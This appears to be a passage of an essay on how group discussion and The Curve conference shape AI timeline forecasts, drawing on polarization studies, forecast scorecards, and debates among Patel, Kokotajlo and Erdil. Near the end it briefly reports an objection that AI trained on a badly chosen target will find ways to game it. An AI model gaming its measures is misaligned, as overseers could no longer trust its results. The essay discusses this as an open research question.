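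The groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and an international treaty on global warming. Participants rated their agreement with each proposal anonymously from 0 to 10, talked for 15 minutes, tried to reach a group verdict, and then rated the proposals anonymously again (Sunstein, *Going to Extremes*, 2009).

On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The Colorado Springs participants went from mostly neutral on the climate treaty to strongly against it. Members of each group also came to agree more with each other. Their anonymous ratings changed as well, so they weren't just being polite in front of the others. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie stressed this result again in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010).

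Psychologists usually offer two explanations. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people raise favor that side, so everyone hears new reasons for what they already believed. People also want the rest of the group to think well of them. Both could easily apply to lunch conversations at an AI company. If talk among locals raised their average forecast by one point a year, it would more than cancel the effect of the conference in the equal-influence example.

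The experiment had no mixed groups, but American federal appeals courts offer a close comparison because they assign judges to panels of three at random. Sunstein and colleagues collected tens of thousands of these judges' votes. Overall, judges appointed by Democrats voted for the liberal side 15 percentage points more often than judges appointed by Republicans. The gap was 34 points when judges sat only with appointees of the same party, so they differed much less on mixed panels.

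This effect can be stronger in one group than another. In gay rights cases, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 57% of the time overall but 100% of the time on all-Democratic panels, while Republican appointees hardly changed, from 16% overall to 14% on all-Republican panels. In cases about abortion, capital punishment and national security, the makeup of the panel made no difference, apparently because the judges' convictions were too strong. People who have published books or scenarios about AI may be equally hard to move. Votes are also weaker evidence of changed opinions than anonymous ratings are, since an outnumbered judge may go along with the others to avoid writing a dissent.

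A mixed group is most likely to avoid polarization when neither side dominates the conversation and members don't have to agree on a verdict. America in One Room met both conditions, and the Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer in their views.

The Curve does not ask its guests for a verdict either, but it is less clear that it represents both sides well. Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that many guests at the 2025 edition were "AGI-pilled", and that people who think AI is practically useless were not as well represented. If guests choose their own sessions, as in the earlier example, and five out of six people in a timelines session expect rapid change, the session is closer to a Boulder discussion group than to a mixed panel. Inviting skeptics to the conference may not prevent polarization if they attend other sessions.

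### Timelines from one edition to the next

If The Curve were weakening the local consensus, its guests would probably give later dates for AGI each year. At first they did. After the 2025 edition, Mowshowitz noted that many people who had expected something "crazy" in 2027 or 2028 now expected it several years later, though some still expected it that soon. But he was describing a change over the whole of 2025, and the conference did not take place until October.

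By October 2026, opinion had swung sharply back toward short timelines. Most people Pariser spoke with expected AI systems to begin taking over AI research in earnest in three to six months. Toner gave a more cautious estimate of five to ten years for a "minimum viable superintelligence", which she still called "Soon".

Part of that change comes from a year having passed. In 2025 Pariser had heard that AI-run research was possibly a few years away, possibly much longer. If "a few years" meant three, someone whose forecast hadn't changed would have said two in 2026. Pariser instead heard three to six months, which puts the expected date at least a year and a half earlier. The comparison is more reliable because he reported on both editions, but he warned that he had seen only a small part of the event, and he spoke to whoever interested him.

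Toner's two talks show that someone can keep an objection but give it less weight. In 2025 she suggested that AI might always be jagged, or uneven in its abilities. In 2026 she still thought some tasks might remain difficult for AI, such as braiding a child's hair or teaching a partner dance, but she asked whether those mattered. She thought a jagged system could be enormously powerful and that building one wouldn't take any extraordinary breakthrough. Pariser's account of the 2025 talk doesn't include her timeline, so we can't tell from it whether that had changed by 2026.

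Kokotajlo's forecasts changed in the same way as the mood at the conference. Between April and November 2025, he moved his median date for strong AGI further into the future. A year later, he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research during 2027.

None of this isolates the effect of the conference, because AI advanced so quickly between editions. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. That same month, weeks before the third edition, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations that describe fluid flow. Someone who followed this news without attending the conference would also have had good reason to shorten their timeline. The conference might have slowed the swing toward short timelines, sped it up, or had no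 effect, and guests' remarks would look much the same in each case.

### A shared belief and a false one

The consensus in the Bay Area could be right even if it is partly the result of friends and colleagues reinforcing one another's beliefs. Schmidt's remark that these people have "convinced themselves" is about how they came to their belief, but when AGI arrives depends on computers, money and research, not on their social ties.

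Social reinforcement affects how much a group's agreement is worth as evidence. Suppose three people each start at 50% on AGI by 2035, and each finds evidence that is four times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Each would then say 80%. If their three pieces of evidence are independent, they should multiply the odds when they compare notes, giving 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is about 98%. Discussion would rightly have made them more extreme. But if all three got their evidence from *AI 2027*, they have only one piece between them and should stay at 80%.

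An outsider who learns that they all read the same thing should therefore ignore how many of them there are, but shouldn't treat their agreement as a sign that *AI 2027* is wrong.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who each start with an independent but imperfect estimate and then keep averaging their neighbors' opinions. They proved that a very large society reaches the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero as the society grows. If one writer keeps 30% of the influence and is wrong by 20 points, that error shifts the consensus by 6 points, however many sensible people join. They also found that how quickly people reach a consensus is unrelated to whether it is correct.

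A yearly conference can noticeably shift the Bay Area's consensus only if its attendees are much more influential than other locals. But if those attendees have all listened to the same two or three skeptics, the community will adopt the skeptics' mistakes along with their corrections.

### How recent forecasts turned out

The best recent evidence on whether the local consensus needs correcting is Todd's (2026) scorecard of forecasts over 18 months, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts he checked, including his own.

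| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
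| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He thinks he made two mistakes. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

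In July 2025, Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to correctly predict what AI would do in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If a conference had persuaded Schmidt to defer to Marcus on this question, Schmidt's forecast would have been worse.

But these results are less independent than they look, because when AI improves faster than expected, it tends to improve on many tests at once, and revenue follows. Anyone who guessed in early 2025 that progress would speed up would have done well on most of the table. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which so far fits the normal technology view. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too optimistic.

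It is also hard to predict a date for AGI from an 18-month record. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. If that pace continued, the scenario's three years to superintelligence would become roughly three and a third to four and a third, ending between summer 2028 and summer 2029. This assumes that the later steps happen at all, which Lambert and Kapoor doubt.

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. If Schmidt's forecast of superintelligence in two to five years stretched the same way, it would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2040. The rule may not hold for forecasts as long as five years, but even if it does, that range is wide enough for nearly everyone at the conference to be right.

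### When moving closer helps

Meeting in the middle makes both sides more accurate if the true probability is closer to the midpoint than to either side's original forecast. Let p be the probability that a perfectly informed forecaster would give, and f a person's forecast. The expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so a change of mind improves the expected score if it brings f closer to p.

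In the earlier example, the locals who attended went from 80% to 65%, which improves their expected score if p is below 72.5%, the midpoint. Suppose the visitors went from 20% to 35%, which improves theirs if p is above 27.5%. Both groups can then expect better scores if p is between 27.5% and 72.5%, even though neither knows who was closer to begin with.

Outside that range, one group becomes more accurate and the other less accurate. On mathematics and coding, nearly everyone's forecasts were too low, so a local who moved toward the visitors' forecasts in 2025 would have lost accuracy. The two sides disagree about whether the same is true of AGI by 2035. The calculation favors holding a conference only for someone who thinks each group has a fair chance of being too extreme.

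### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's doubts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about timelines in autumn 2026 and explained why at length. Earlier that year, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This is a much larger change than any the fourteen writers reported after The Curve in 2025.

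Patel credits three months of debating people on and off his podcast, along with AI's progress in mathematics. He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, including METR's findings about Anthropic and the company's own report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in one summer.

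Patel mainly argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models, and care little whether anyone can explain why those methods work. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could improve their models considerably.

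In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel answered some of the readers who disagreed with him. One said he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like this. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He expects that it will be enough for AI to be very good at AI research, because the systems it produces will be better at everything else.

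A second reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in deciding what to measure, since an AI will find ways to game a badly chosen target. Patel suggested some targets that are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are sensible measures, but they don't fully answer Wu's objection, because a company also has to guess which small improvements will still work in a much larger model. Models also did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a new training method.

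Patel's conversion shows why it is hard to separate persuasion by friends from persuasion by evidence, because friends often bring the evidence. He thanks Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, for working with him on significant parts of the essay, which gives some support to the view that the people around him changed his mind. But METR's estimate and the results in mathematics would be the same if he had written alone.

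Ege Erdil has seen much the same evidence and remains less convinced. He was one of the two researchers interviewed in "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", which was among the things that puzzled Steve Newman and led him to make The Curve an annual event. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, which suggests that the leading AI companies employ people who doubt the consensus. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

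They disagree mainly about whether AI can make itself vastly better with fixed computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to keep finding more efficient ways to use what they have, with each improvement speeding up the next. Erdil thinks this is possible, but that the evidence for a loop lasting that long is too weak to give it much credence. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought. Both think even Erdil's figure is high enough that society needs a serious plan.

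For 2027, Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. By the start of 2029, everyone will know whether the intelligence explosion has happened, but that one result will be weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. If Kokotajlo's probability is taken as 50%, against Erdil's 20%, no explosion would favor Erdil by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1, and an explosion would favor Kokotajlo by 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1.
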